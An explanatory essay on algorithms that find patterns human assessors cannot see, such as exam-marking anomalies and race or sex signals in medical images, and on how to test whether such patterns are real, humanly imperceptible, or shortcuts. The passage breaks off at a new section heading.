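# Algorithms that detect patterns human assessors cannot perceive, and how they shift assessment decisions

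## What these systems detect and why assessors cannot see it

An assessment is a judgement about a person or a case that follows rules and has consequences, such as an exam mark, a diagnosis, or a decision about benefits or credit. People make most of these judgements, but some of the organisations responsible for them now use or are trying out software that finds patterns assessors cannot perceive, either in the material they are assessing or in their own past decisions. Officially, the software usually only supports human review, and the European Union's AI Act can exempt some of it from its high-risk rules for that reason. The software's output may still change what the assessor decides.

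School exams in England illustrate the difference between an assessor and a reviewer. About 1.3 million students took GCSEs (the exams at around sixteen) and A-levels (at around eighteen) in 2025, according to evidence in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026). Suppose that an examiner, the assessor, has just marked 400 biology scripts. Before the exam board releases results, a senior colleague, the reviewer, marks some of her scripts again and can change her marks. Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England, calls both of them assessors. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes its definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The distinction is useful here because the software often comes in after the assessor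 has finished and before the reviewer has begun.

Exam boards checked marking long before they had AI. Senior examiners can first mark a few scripts, which the board then adds to an examiner's queue as "seeds", or two examiners of equal rank can mark the same script. Pinot de Moira (2010), in *Identifying Errant Markers*, found that double marking by peers was more likely than seeding to expose an errant examiner. She also concluded that checks that rely on sampling do little to make the marks themselves more reliable, and mostly identify examiners for retraining. Software could in principle check every script, which explains much of its appeal.

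AQA, England's biggest exam board, planned a research trial in the summer of 2024 to compare AI marks with those of senior examiners and find "any aberrancy in the marking of particular individuals", the education magazine Tes (2024) reported. The trial would not change any student's mark. In January 2026 Sir Ian Bauckham, head of the exams regulator Ofqual, told MPs that AI could "detect for example unexpected patterns in examiners' marking" but was not ready to mark alone, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. The same week, Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) described AI as promising for quality assurance and marker training, and repeated that a mark from AI alone breaks the current rules, which require a human judgement.

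### Patterns in cases and patterns in decisions

One of the two kinds of system used here looks for case patterns, which are regularities in the material being assessed. It takes in an exam script, a scan or a claim and returns a score or marks the suspicious spot. To build it, developers need cases with known answers, such as scans of patients later diagnosed with cancer or scripts that senior examiners have already marked.

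The other kind detects decision patterns, which are regularities in how assessors have decided over time. Such a system does not need to read the script. It can use the record of who gave which mark, when and in what order, to calculate what past decisions in similar cases would predict. Those past decisions are the reference pattern, and the system issues a deviation flag when a new decision departs from it.

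A case-pattern system flags a script that may deserve a different mark. A deviation flag shows only that a mark is far from earlier ones, which may all be wrong in the same way. If examiners have undermarked a certain type of answer for years, the system will flag the first examiner who marks it correctly.

AQA's trial mixed the two. The model predicted a mark from the answer, and the board hoped to learn about the examiner from the differences between predicted and actual marks. In the earlier research that Tes described, AI and senior examiners agreed on 80% of marks for biology questions worth three or four marks, and on 65% for longer answers worth six. The model therefore departed from the standard it was meant to reproduce on one short answer in five, so a single disagreement shows almost nothing about the person who marked the answer, but a few hundred answers show more. If a sound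 examiner disagrees with the model on 20% of answers, chance will typically move that share by about 2 percentage points over 400 independent answers. An examiner who disagrees on 30% is well outside what chance would usually produce, although an unusual batch of scripts could also explain the difference.

### Why a pattern escapes people

Some signals are too faint for human assessors to see. Pancreatic cancer causes no early symptoms, and doctors usually find it too late for a cure. *Accelerated Pancreatic Volume Loss as a Potential Pre-Diagnostic Imaging Biomarker* reports automatic measurements of the pancreas on old CT scans of 40 people who later developed the cancer and 61 who did not. The pancreas shrank faster in those who developed cancer, and the difference was detectable more than a year before diagnosis. The sample is small, so the finding needs to be tested in a larger one.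 In a better-known 2022 study, which *Personalized Medical Approach in Gastrointestinal Surgical Oncology* summarises, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a classifier on scans from 3 to 36 months before diagnosis. *Challenges of early detection of pancreatic cancer* reports that it correctly classified 95% of those scans and 90% of the control scans. The classifier also outperformed two radiologists.

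A signal can also be spread across many features, each nearly useless alone. For example, an image might have 100 independent measurements, each averaging slightly higher in positive cases than in negative ones, by a fifth of its standard deviation. Someone using one measurement to pick the positive case from a pair would be right 56% of the time. Adding up all 100 makes the gap between the two groups a hundred times larger but the standard deviation only ten times larger, which raises the success rate to 92%. Adding up faint cues is most of what a trained model does, and people are bad at it. Models that predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray seem to use this sort of signal. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021) found that the signal persisted across all regions of the image and from coarse shapes to fine detail.

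Other patterns appear only across many cases. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) analysed marks from a large American university that uses Canvas, a platform on which staff grade assignments. Work graded later received lower scores and less polite comments, and led to more requests for a regrade. Canvas sorts submissions by surname, so this disadvantaged students late in the alphabet. Students with the initial Z were at position 40 in the grading order on average, and those with A were at position 8. When graders worked backwards from Z, the disadvantage moved to the early initials, which is good evidence that the order caused it, not the names. No grader could have noticed this from her own marking. If being graded late lowered a mark by half a point out of 100, and marks otherwise had a standard deviation of ten points, it would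 take about 3,200 early and 3,200 late assignments for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

Some data do not register with the senses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and text from such a model tends to contain more high-probability words than human writing does. Software can compute a figure for every word, while a reader gets at most an impression of smoothness. Keystroke timing is also missing from the finished essay. *Can You See Me Think?* (2025) describes a writing interface that saves a timestamped copy of the text when the writer begins to delete, and opens a new log only after the writer has left the backspace key alone for three seconds. Researchers use keystrokes to look for non-original text in writing tests, and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) draws on this work. However, *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal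 Fingerprint?* (2026) cites an attack that forges the timing.

Keystrokes differ from the other examples because the examiner doesn't have the log that records them. With a chart of the pauses, she might well spot a paragraph that was entered all at once. Word probabilities, by contrast, are calculated from text she has already read.

### Imperceptible or only overlooked

A pattern is imperceptible, in the strict sense, if assessors cannot detect it from the same material even when told to look for it. An overlooked pattern is different because assessors can confirm it once someone points it out. For example, an examiner who missed half an answer on an extra sheet can find it once she has the page number.

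Breast screening offers the best figures on how often each occurs, because radiologists can re-examine the old images when a woman with a negative result is diagnosed with cancer before her next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) had three experienced radiologists review the images for 46 such cancers in Norway. Although the radiologists knew where the biopsy had confirmed each tumour, they found nothing at the site to warrant recalling the woman in 19 cases (41%). Eight cancers (17%) were obvious in hindsight, and the rest showed subtle or non-specific signs. A commercial AI system marked the right spot in 16 of the 46 cases, but in only one of the 19. Ten of its 16 correct marks fell on obvious or subtle signs that the radiologists could also see.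 In this small sample, the system mostly found what people had overlooked.

*How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), an older and larger Norwegian review, gives a different picture. It examined 120 interval cancers to which an earlier version of the same system had given its highest risk score. In 37 of them, the system marked the correct site although the radiologists classed the old image as negative. The selection favours the system, since every case already had the top score. In 13 of the 37, the radiologists saw a feature but judged it harmless, which leaves 24 cases with a correct mark and nothing visible. Some of those marks may have been correct by chance, given that the system marked the wrong place in 27 of the 120, but it seems unlikely that all of them were.

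When a flag concerns something the reviewer overlooked, she can settle the matter by checking the extra sheet or the marked spot. If it concerns something she cannot perceive, looking again does not help, and neither her failure to find anything nor her agreement is evidence of whether the flag is correct. She can rely on the system's past record, order another kind of evidence, such as an ultrasound or a fresh marking by a second examiner, or disregard the flag.

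Koch and colleagues' figures suggest that interval cancers would in theory fall by about 30% if every woman with the highest score had further tests and these found the cancer at the marked site. But radiologists decide whom to recall, and only 25 of the correctly marked cancers showed obvious or subtle signs, equal to about 8% of the 305 interval cancers in the underlying data.

### How often a flag is right

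A reviewer who must rely on a system's record needs a few measures to interpret it. For example, a system might check 10,000 marked scripts and flag those whose mark is probably wrong. A wrong mark is called a "positive" here because it is what the system is meant to find. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive, in this example 2%, or 200 scripts. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the system flags. At 90% sensitivity, it flags 180 of the wrong marks and misses 20. Specificity is the share of negatives that the system does not flag. At 95% specificity, it passes 9,310 of the 9,800 correct marks and flags the other 490.

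| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mark | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound mark | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of 670 flags, 180 are correct, which is 27%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value:

share of correct flags = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The share of flags that are correct is lower than the roughly 90% many people expect. Negatives outnumber positives by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the positives can. With the same system, 82% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 20%, and about 8% at a base rate of 0.5%.

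Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the reviewer can confirm. If the errors are visible but were overlooked, she opens 670 scripts, corrects 180 marks and loses some time on the other 490. If she cannot perceive what triggered the flags, she cannot tell the 180 from the 490, and trusting every flag would make more marks wrong than it corrected.

Human assessors also raise false alarms. Koch and colleagues report long-run rates for the Norwegian screening programme, where two radiologists read every examination: 3.2% of examinations led to a recall, 0.56% led to a cancer being found at screening, and 0.18% were followed by an interval cancer. Roughly one recall in six therefore found a cancer. If every interval cancer counts as a miss, the programme's sensitivity is about 76% and its specificity about 97%. The 76% is slightly too low, because some of those tumours had probably not yet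 formed at screening.

Most systems return a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case is flagged. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. To compare systems without fixing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC (the area under the curve that plots this trade-off), which equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 56% and 92% in the example of the hundred measurements were AUCs of 0.56 and 0.92.

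The AUC does not account for the base rate, which readers of impressive papers often overlook. Mukherjee and colleagues' pancreas classifier had an AUC of 0.98. Suppose a hospital ran it on everyone who came for a CT scan, and one in a thousand of them had an undiagnosed pancreatic cancer. If it correctly classified 95% of the scans with cancer and 90% of those without, fewer than one in a hundred of the patients it flagged would have pancreatic cancer.

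In a Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave three radiologists the old images of 119 interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones, without telling them where the tumours were. The radiologists would have investigated 37 of the cancers further and saw no sufficient reason to investigate the other 82. An AI system then scored each image from 0 to 100. At a cut-off of 50, it flagged 51% of the 37 and 13.4% of the 82, and the paper concludes that it can identify risk in some cancers where radiologists saw nothing. But in the paper's reference group, the same cut-off also flags 13.4% of women without breast cancer. Taken at face value, this means that a flag at that cut-off does not change the odds that a woman has one of these unseen cancers. The match between the two rates is rough,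 though, because 13.4% of the 82 is only eleven women and the reference figures come from the system's vendor.

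## Testing that a pattern is real and that people cannot perceive it

Anyone who claims that software detects a pattern assessors cannot see has to show both that the pattern exists and that people miss it. Developers put most of their effort into showing that the pattern exists. They test the model on new cases, repeat the test at other sites, and look for ordinary explanations of its success. A complete test also requires giving trained people the same material and asking them the same question. Researchers sometimes skip this step because it seems obvious that nobody could do the task.

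### Held-out data

Image classifiers can have tens of millions of adjustable parameters and can memorise the cases they learn from, so a high score on those cases means little. Developers therefore set some cases aside before training and use them only for the final score. A model that has only memorised its training cases will rank these held-out cases no better than chance, with an AUC near 0.5. Developers must also keep all images of the same person on one side of the split. If a patient's left eye is in the training data and her right eye is in the test data, the model may score well by matching the two eyes, without having learned anything general. Marking software has the same problem when one candidate's answers fall on both sides of the split.

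Held-out data also lose their value with repeated use. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell men's eyes from women's in fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists do not learn to recognise sex from these images. From visualisations of what the network responded to, the team listed 14 differences that might explain its success, then measured them in 100 new images. Nine differed significantly between men and women, but only five of those did so in a further 400 images. The optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, measured about 0.7 standard deviations larger in men in the 100 images but only 0.12 larger in the 400, a difference that could easily have been chance.

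Small test sets can give misleading results even when nobody has used them before. As a control, Delavari and colleagues trained the same network on randomly shuffled labels, so it had no real pattern to learn. On 240 held-out images from Vancouver, this control network had an AUC of 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.351 to 0.495), which is significantly worse than guessing by the usual standard. One possible reason is that the hospital supplied an average of two images per patient, but the calculation treated each image as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. The properly trained network scored 0.73 on the same images.

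### Other sites and later patients

A hospital's scanners, image processing and patient mix can leave traces in its data that a model relies on. Data from held-out patients at the same hospital contain the same traces, so only data from elsewhere can reveal the problem. The usual sign of failure is a high score at the original hospital and a much lower score at others.

Researchers have replicated sex prediction from retinal photographs, but with varying accuracy. Delavari and colleagues report that Poplin and colleagues started this line of work in 2018, training on about 1.8 million images and reaching an AUC of 0.97. Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. A later model, in Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs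 using automated deep learning*, was right for 86.5% of held-out images and 78.6% of images from another site. Among eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, it was right for 69.4%. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained and tested their models on a mixed clinical population and got an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina.

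By 2025, much smaller datasets were enough for a useful result. A University of British Columbia team used nearly 3,000 images from patients with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels. Their paper, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, reports accuracy equal to or better than earlier models with small training sets. Several independent groups have now found that retinal photographs contain information about sex. How well a model can identify sex from them depends on the patients and the size of the training set, so 0.97 is not a figure to expect in an ordinary clinic.

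A prospective test is stricter than a test on an outside dataset. The developers fix the model and its cut-off before the new cases arrive, so they cannot choose a favourable dataset afterwards. The test also shows whether the pattern still holds when the equipment or the mix of patients changes. For an exam board, this would mean fixing the software before the summer session and testing it on that summer's scripts. Delavari and colleagues used images that hospitals already had, as did the race studies described below, so none of these results shows how a fixed model would perform on future patients.

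### Known explanations

A pattern that also appears at other sites may still reflect something familiar. Researchers can check this by predicting the trait from the suspected factor alone, without the image. They can also compare only cases in which that factor is the same, or remove it from the image and see whether the model still works. If a model appears to detect careless marking, for example, its developers should test how well answer length alone predicts the same flags.

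*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested models on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. Further experiments suggested that the models predicted race from confounders, here meaning other traits that differ on average between racial groups.

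These checks can exclude only explanations that somebody thought of and measured. Records are also less detailed than images. A patient's file may record an enlarged heart only as present or absent, while the X-ray shows its size and shape. A weak prediction from the file therefore does not rule out that heart disease contributes to a strong prediction from the image.

### Race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

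*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues, reports an unusually thorough set of these checks. The team trained standard image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race. The categories were Asian, Black and White for chest X-rays, and only Black and White for all other images. The team left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them differently, and some other groups because they were too small.

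| Material | Patients | AUC, held-out patients | AUC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 208,991 in three datasets | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 512, plus 254 and 560 in the outside datasets | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | none |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.91–0.92 | none |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87–0.91 | none |

The neck and hand results are given as ranges because the paper's tables disagree slightly. The chest X-ray models performed almost as well on another hospital's data. Models trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital location also did well, which is evidence against equipment differences as the explanation. However, the outside tests all used American data, and the mammogram, neck and hand models had no outside test.

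Known explanatory factors predicted race poorly on their own. Body-mass index had an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Breast density and age together also reached 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms. Age, sex, disease and body build combined reached only 0.65, while the image models exceeded 0.95.

Controlling for possible explanations made little difference. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.95 among patients whose chest X-rays showed no disease, and between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of similar body-mass index. The team also capped the brightness of the images at 60% to remove information about bone density, which differs on average between Black and White patients. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

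When the team trained a model on data with equal disease distribution, the AUC fell to 0.75. The main text does not explain the drop. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the model may have had too little data to learn from, but disease may also carry part of the signal. The abstract's claim that race detection is not due to proxies is therefore stronger than this result supports. In their discussion, Gichoya and colleagues more cautiously accept that a combination of known features could be partly responsible.

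The team also cropped and degraded the chest X-rays, which can reveal whether a model depends on something local, such as a technician's marker in the corner. In the preprint, removing any one of nine equal patches left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A model given only one patch scored 0.87 or 0.88 if the patch came from the top row, but 0.60 if it came from the bottom centre. At 160 by 160 pixels, the published AUC was still above 0.95, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than chance. Noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

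Banerjee and colleagues also examined a network trained to detect disease. They froze it and trained only a new final layer to predict race from what the network already computed. The AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across racial groups. The network therefore contained information about race that it had not been trained to find, although this does not show that it used that information for diagnosis.

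The evidence about human experts is much thinner. The preprint states that they cannot do the task. The published paper's abstract states a little more cautiously that they often cannot, and its discussion states that people generally do not think it possible. Its introduction refers to a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that race is almost impossible to identify from medical images. Five radiologists took part, but they judged heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model. The main text reports no test in which radiologists tried to identify a patient's race from ordinary X-rays.

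A formal test of human perception is hardly necessary for some of the altered images, because the team filtered out coarse structure until the radiologists could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray, and the model still performed well. For ordinary X-rays, the claim that experts cannot see race is plausible but untested. Radiologists do not routinely know a patient's race when they read an image, so they have had little chance to learn what it might look like.

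### Race from maps of retinal vessels

Pigment is an obvious explanation for racial differences in retinal photographs because it differs on average between Black and White patients. In *Not Color Blind*, Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested whether a common processing step removes it. Developers of software for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, often convert the photographs into grey maps of the blood vessels, using a network that calculates the probability that each pixel belongs to a main vessel. They had assumed that this conversion eliminates pigment.

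The study used 4,095 images from 245 infants, 94 of them Black and 151 White. The team measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against sensitivity. A perfect ranking scores 1, while random scoring gives the share of positives, which would be about 0.39 here if Black infants are the positive class. When the team combined all the images of each infant, the colour photographs scored 1.000 and the grey vessel maps 0.995. But the test set contained only 70 infants, from the same research programme, and the team did not test on an outside dataset.

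The team then removed more information by making every vessel pixel equally bright, reducing each vessel to a line one pixel wide, and discarding the pixels with the highest or lowest values. Performance fell as they raised the lower cut-off but stayed above chance. One set of maps kept only pixel values of 10 or less on a scale from 0 to 255, so the images looked completely black. The models still scored between 0.945 and 0.994 per infant.

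People miss some of the detail in these maps because it is too dark to see. When the researchers turned all the faint pixels white, many marks appeared outside the main vessels. A fair test of human readers would have to include the brightened maps. Coyner and colleagues leave open whether the vessels themselves differ or whether the mapping network responds differently to darker eyes.

Researchers have since looked beyond images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Staff can read each of these measurements directly from a chart.

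### Giving people the same task

In a fair test, human readers see the same images as the model at the same quality, answer the same question, and can zoom in or change the contrast. They also need practice with feedback, because the model learned from thousands of labelled examples. If they then do better than chance, the pattern is at least partly perceptible.

The test also has to be large enough to detect a modest ability. Suppose five readers each look at 20 pairs of images and pick the positive case in each. Over 100 independent answers, chance typically moves the score by about 5 percentage points. If the readers' true success rate were 60%, the researchers would have only about an even chance of getting a statistically significant result. The other half of the time, they might wrongly report that people cannot see the pattern.

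Delavari and colleagues ran a larger test with 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had no experience with retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and had to choose the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither of which differed significantly from chance. Based on the spread of the ophthalmologists' scores, their true average could have been as high as about 54%, so any ability they had was slight. Because people chose within pairs, the percentages can be read as AUCs. The ophthalmologists' AUC was therefore 0.52, compared with 0.97 for Poplin and colleagues' model.

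Everyone then received about 15 minutes of training. A short presentation described the features that the team had found with the network's help, such as a darker area around the optic disc in men and more prominent vessels in the upper quadrant nearest the temple. Participants then practiced on 50 pairs with feedback. In a new round of 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists were right 65.9% of the time and the others 66.2%. The network had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets, so the participants did about as well as the model that had helped the team find the features.

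The experiment had no comparison group that repeated the test without training, so some of the gain may have come from practice. It also did not show how long the skill lasts. But both groups improved by 14 percentage points, a large gain that changes how to interpret the first round. The ophthalmologists knew from the start that they were looking for a difference between men and women, and they failed because nobody had told them which features to look at.

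Professional experience did not help before or after the training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Biederman and Shiffrar on sexing day-old chicks, a task thought to require years of practice. Novices quickly performed as well as professionals once someone explained a simple distinguishing feature to them. In both cases, the hard part seems to have been finding the feature, and a model can help with that.

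Other describable features also carry information about sex. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites earlier work by the same group, in which measurements such as the position of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Delavari and colleagues object that this work tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests, which can produce false positives. Because a computer combined the measurements, the result does not show that a person could judge them by eye.

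People can learn part of the pattern that distinguishes sex in retinal photographs in a quarter of an hour, so it is too simple to call it imperceptible. The 2025 paper on diabetic eyes still describes sex as something ophthalmologists cannot detect above chance, although the same laboratory had already taught a group of them to detect it. The trained readers scored 0.66 and the best model 0.97, a gap that may shrink if someone finds more features to teach. Anyone who claims that people cannot see a pattern should state what training the readers had, because the claim may stop being true with more training.

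### When models and experts fail on the same images

Sometimes the model does no better than the people. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of network on a large public collection of dermatoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If each network had made the same number of errors at random, the expected overlap would have been between zero and three images.

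Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the most difficult images and 80 control images that every network had classified correctly. They did not know the true diagnoses or the networks' predictions. Their majority diagnosis was right for 66.2% of the control images but only 29.6% of the difficult ones. For melanoma, the most dangerous diagnosis on the list, sensitivity fell from 90% to 53%. They recognised none of the basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, among the difficult images.

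Cino and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the true diagnosis, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper's tables of diagnoses imply that chance agreement on the difficult images was about 23%, because melanoma was common in both the true diagnoses and the dermatologists' answers. The dermatologists' actual agreement was only slightly higher, at 29.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.08. For the control images, kappa was 0.61. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images.

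These figures probably understate the difficulty, because they cover only images for which the dermatologists reached a usable majority (152 of the 190 difficult images and 74 of the 80 controls). But the control images were easy for every network, so the study compares two extremes. An ordinary set of images would fall somewhere between them in difficulty.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain much of the result. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the diagnosis for 254 of the difficult images, and a laboratory had examined the tissue in 245 of these. Poor image quality explains some failures, but probably not most. Cino and colleagues call it a primary driver in the abstract but only a partial explanation of the errors in the conclusion. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other quality problems. Even if all 18 were among the difficult ones,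 more than 170 others would remain.

The most likely explanation is that many of these photographs do not contain enough information for a diagnosis. The study cannot prove this, because all five networks were trained on the same collection and had broadly similar designs. A different model might still detect a diagnostic pattern, just as a network found features in the retina that ophthalmologists had missed. Until a model succeeds on these images where people fail, they are not evidence of a pattern that people cannot perceive. A dermatologist who is unsure about such a lesion gains little from looking at the photograph again or from the output of one of these networks, and needs a tissue sample.

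## Finding out what the pattern stands for

A model can do well on new cases and still detect the wrong thing. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by placing a drain in the chest, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. A network that has learned to recognise drains will find many collapsed lungs in a hospital's archive, but it will miss untreated patients. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for detecting such errors, lists chest drains among the documented cases in medical imaging.

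The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable connection with what the model is supposed to assess. Scanners, hospitals and image processing can all introduce shortcuts. A proxy is a feature that carries information about another trait, such as race or sex. One feature can be both. If a marking model gives higher marks to an essay structure that only expensive schools teach, the structure is both a shortcut and a proxy for the parents' income.

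### Beer, beans and hospitals

*The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), by Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, showed how easily models learn shortcuts. The researchers took more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a national osteoarthritis project, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, and trained networks to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans from ResNet18, a small standard network. The researchers attribute these results to confounding factors such as differences in X-ray equipment, rather than to chance or "a hidden truth about beans or beer" in the knees.

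Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that the models still picked up other patterns after the team removed variables such as the machine's manufacturer or the site. The models could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

The beer result may come partly from differences between male and female patients. On average, men drink more beer than women and have larger knee bones. A model that used bone size as a proxy for sex would keep working at any hospital where men drink more beer than women. Good results at another site therefore make a scanner shortcut less likely, but they are weak evidence about whether the model relies on a proxy.

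The hospital an X-ray came from can also help a network predict the diagnosis. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks performed significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on. Networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system and department with extremely high accuracy.

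Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and pneumonia appears on 30% of them at one hospital and 2% at the other. A model that recognises only the hospital will have an AUC of 0.76 on the pooled images but 0.5 within either hospital, because it has learned nothing about lungs. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes the same kind of mistake during the pandemic, when some Covid-19 models learned which institution had taken an image.

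### Removing parts of the input

Researchers can test a suspected shortcut by covering it in the images. Physics World describes a study of the labels that appear on most radiographs. Networks trained to find abnormalities in the original images had an AUC of 0.844, and those trained on images with the labels covered had an AUC of 0.857. A network given only the labels still reached 0.638.

The label-only result shows that the labels contain information about the diagnosis, and the covered-label result shows that a network can predict the diagnosis without them. Neither result shows how much the original network relied on the labels, because the researchers trained a new network for each condition. To find that out, they would have to run the original network on the test images with the labels covered.

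Another test is to cover the relevant part of the image, which should make a sound model fail. Sourget and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, masked different regions and found that networks could use irrelevant parts of medical images. The AUCs gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in glaucoma detection from photographs of the back of the eye. With the eye photographs, they also found that a model can focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature within it, and masks cannot separate two features in the same place.

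Masks don't help much when a signal runs through the whole image. For example, models could still detect race in chest X-rays no matter which single patch was removed. Masks also leave sharp edges, which a model may learn to use as a new shortcut.

### Testing by group and by site

Average accuracy can hide poor results for some groups. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* tested a model for detecting obstructed airways on routine chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower for Asian patients than for White patients, and its specificity was 14 points higher. Sensitivity was 46 points lower for patients aged 18 to 44 than for those aged 65 to 74.

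Obstruction was less common in the groups with low sensitivity. Sensitivity may be low in these groups because the model detects signs of youth and lowers its estimate. This would make the model more accurate on average, but it would miss more of the young people who are ill. The subgroup results are consistent with this explanation, but they cannot show which features the model uses.

The test also needs enough positive cases in each group. With 25 ill patients and a true sensitivity of 50%, chance typically moves the measured sensitivity by about 10 percentage points. Someone also has to record the trait. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if a model misclassified every Black patient, radiologists would not be able to tell from the images, so a reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot replace this test.

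### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image by how much they influenced the model's output. LIME, a common method for making one, divides the image into patches and hides random combinations of them. It records how the output changes each time and fits a simple formula that gives each patch a weight. The heat map highlights the patches with the largest weights.

*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (Poudel and Veksler, 2026) uses LIME to compare three models trained to detect lung cancer on CT images from one Iraqi centre. A ResNet50 network classified 98.6% of the test images correctly, a smaller convolutional network 97.9%, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares, 93.8%. The correlations between the models' predicted probabilities exceeded 0.99, but the correlations between their LIME explanations were only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel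 and Veksler conclude that the models reached nearly identical predictions through fundamentally different visual reasoning.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. LIME hides patches at random, so two runs on the same model can produce different maps. If the noise is about equally strong for both models, then:

true correlation ≈ observed correlation ÷ correlation between repeated runs on one model

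If repeated runs correlate at 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.25 would mean a true correlation of about 0.28, and the models would rely on different areas. But if repeated runs correlate at only 0.3, the true correlation would be about 0.83. Poudel and Veksler do not report repeated runs. Even if the models do rely on different areas, one of them isn't necessarily wrong, because a tumour can change both its own area and the tissue around it.

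The two models' predictions also agree surprisingly closely. Their probabilities correlate at 0.99, although the transformer's error rate was about 5 percentage points higher than the ResNet50's, so the probabilities must have been close even when the diagnoses differed.

In the images that the models misclassified, the highlighted patches lay mostly outside the lungs. Such patches would be a useful warning sign if the finding held up elsewhere. But the test set was a tenth of 1,190 images, so at these accuracies the three models together would have made only about a dozen errors. Poudel and Veksler acknowledge the limits of using one site and one explanation method.

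An assessor who sees a bright area outside the lungs on the map has a reason to distrust the output. A bright area inside the lungs is much less informative, because the model may still be using the wrong feature there, and an equally accurate model might have highlighted another spot. The map may also be incomplete. Murtaza (2026) notes in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* that many of these methods show only the smallest set of features the classifier needs.

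A heat map therefore helps mainly when an assessor has overlooked something she can confirm by looking at the marked spot. Whether such explanations make people less likely to follow wrong outputs is a separate question.

### Images that change one feature

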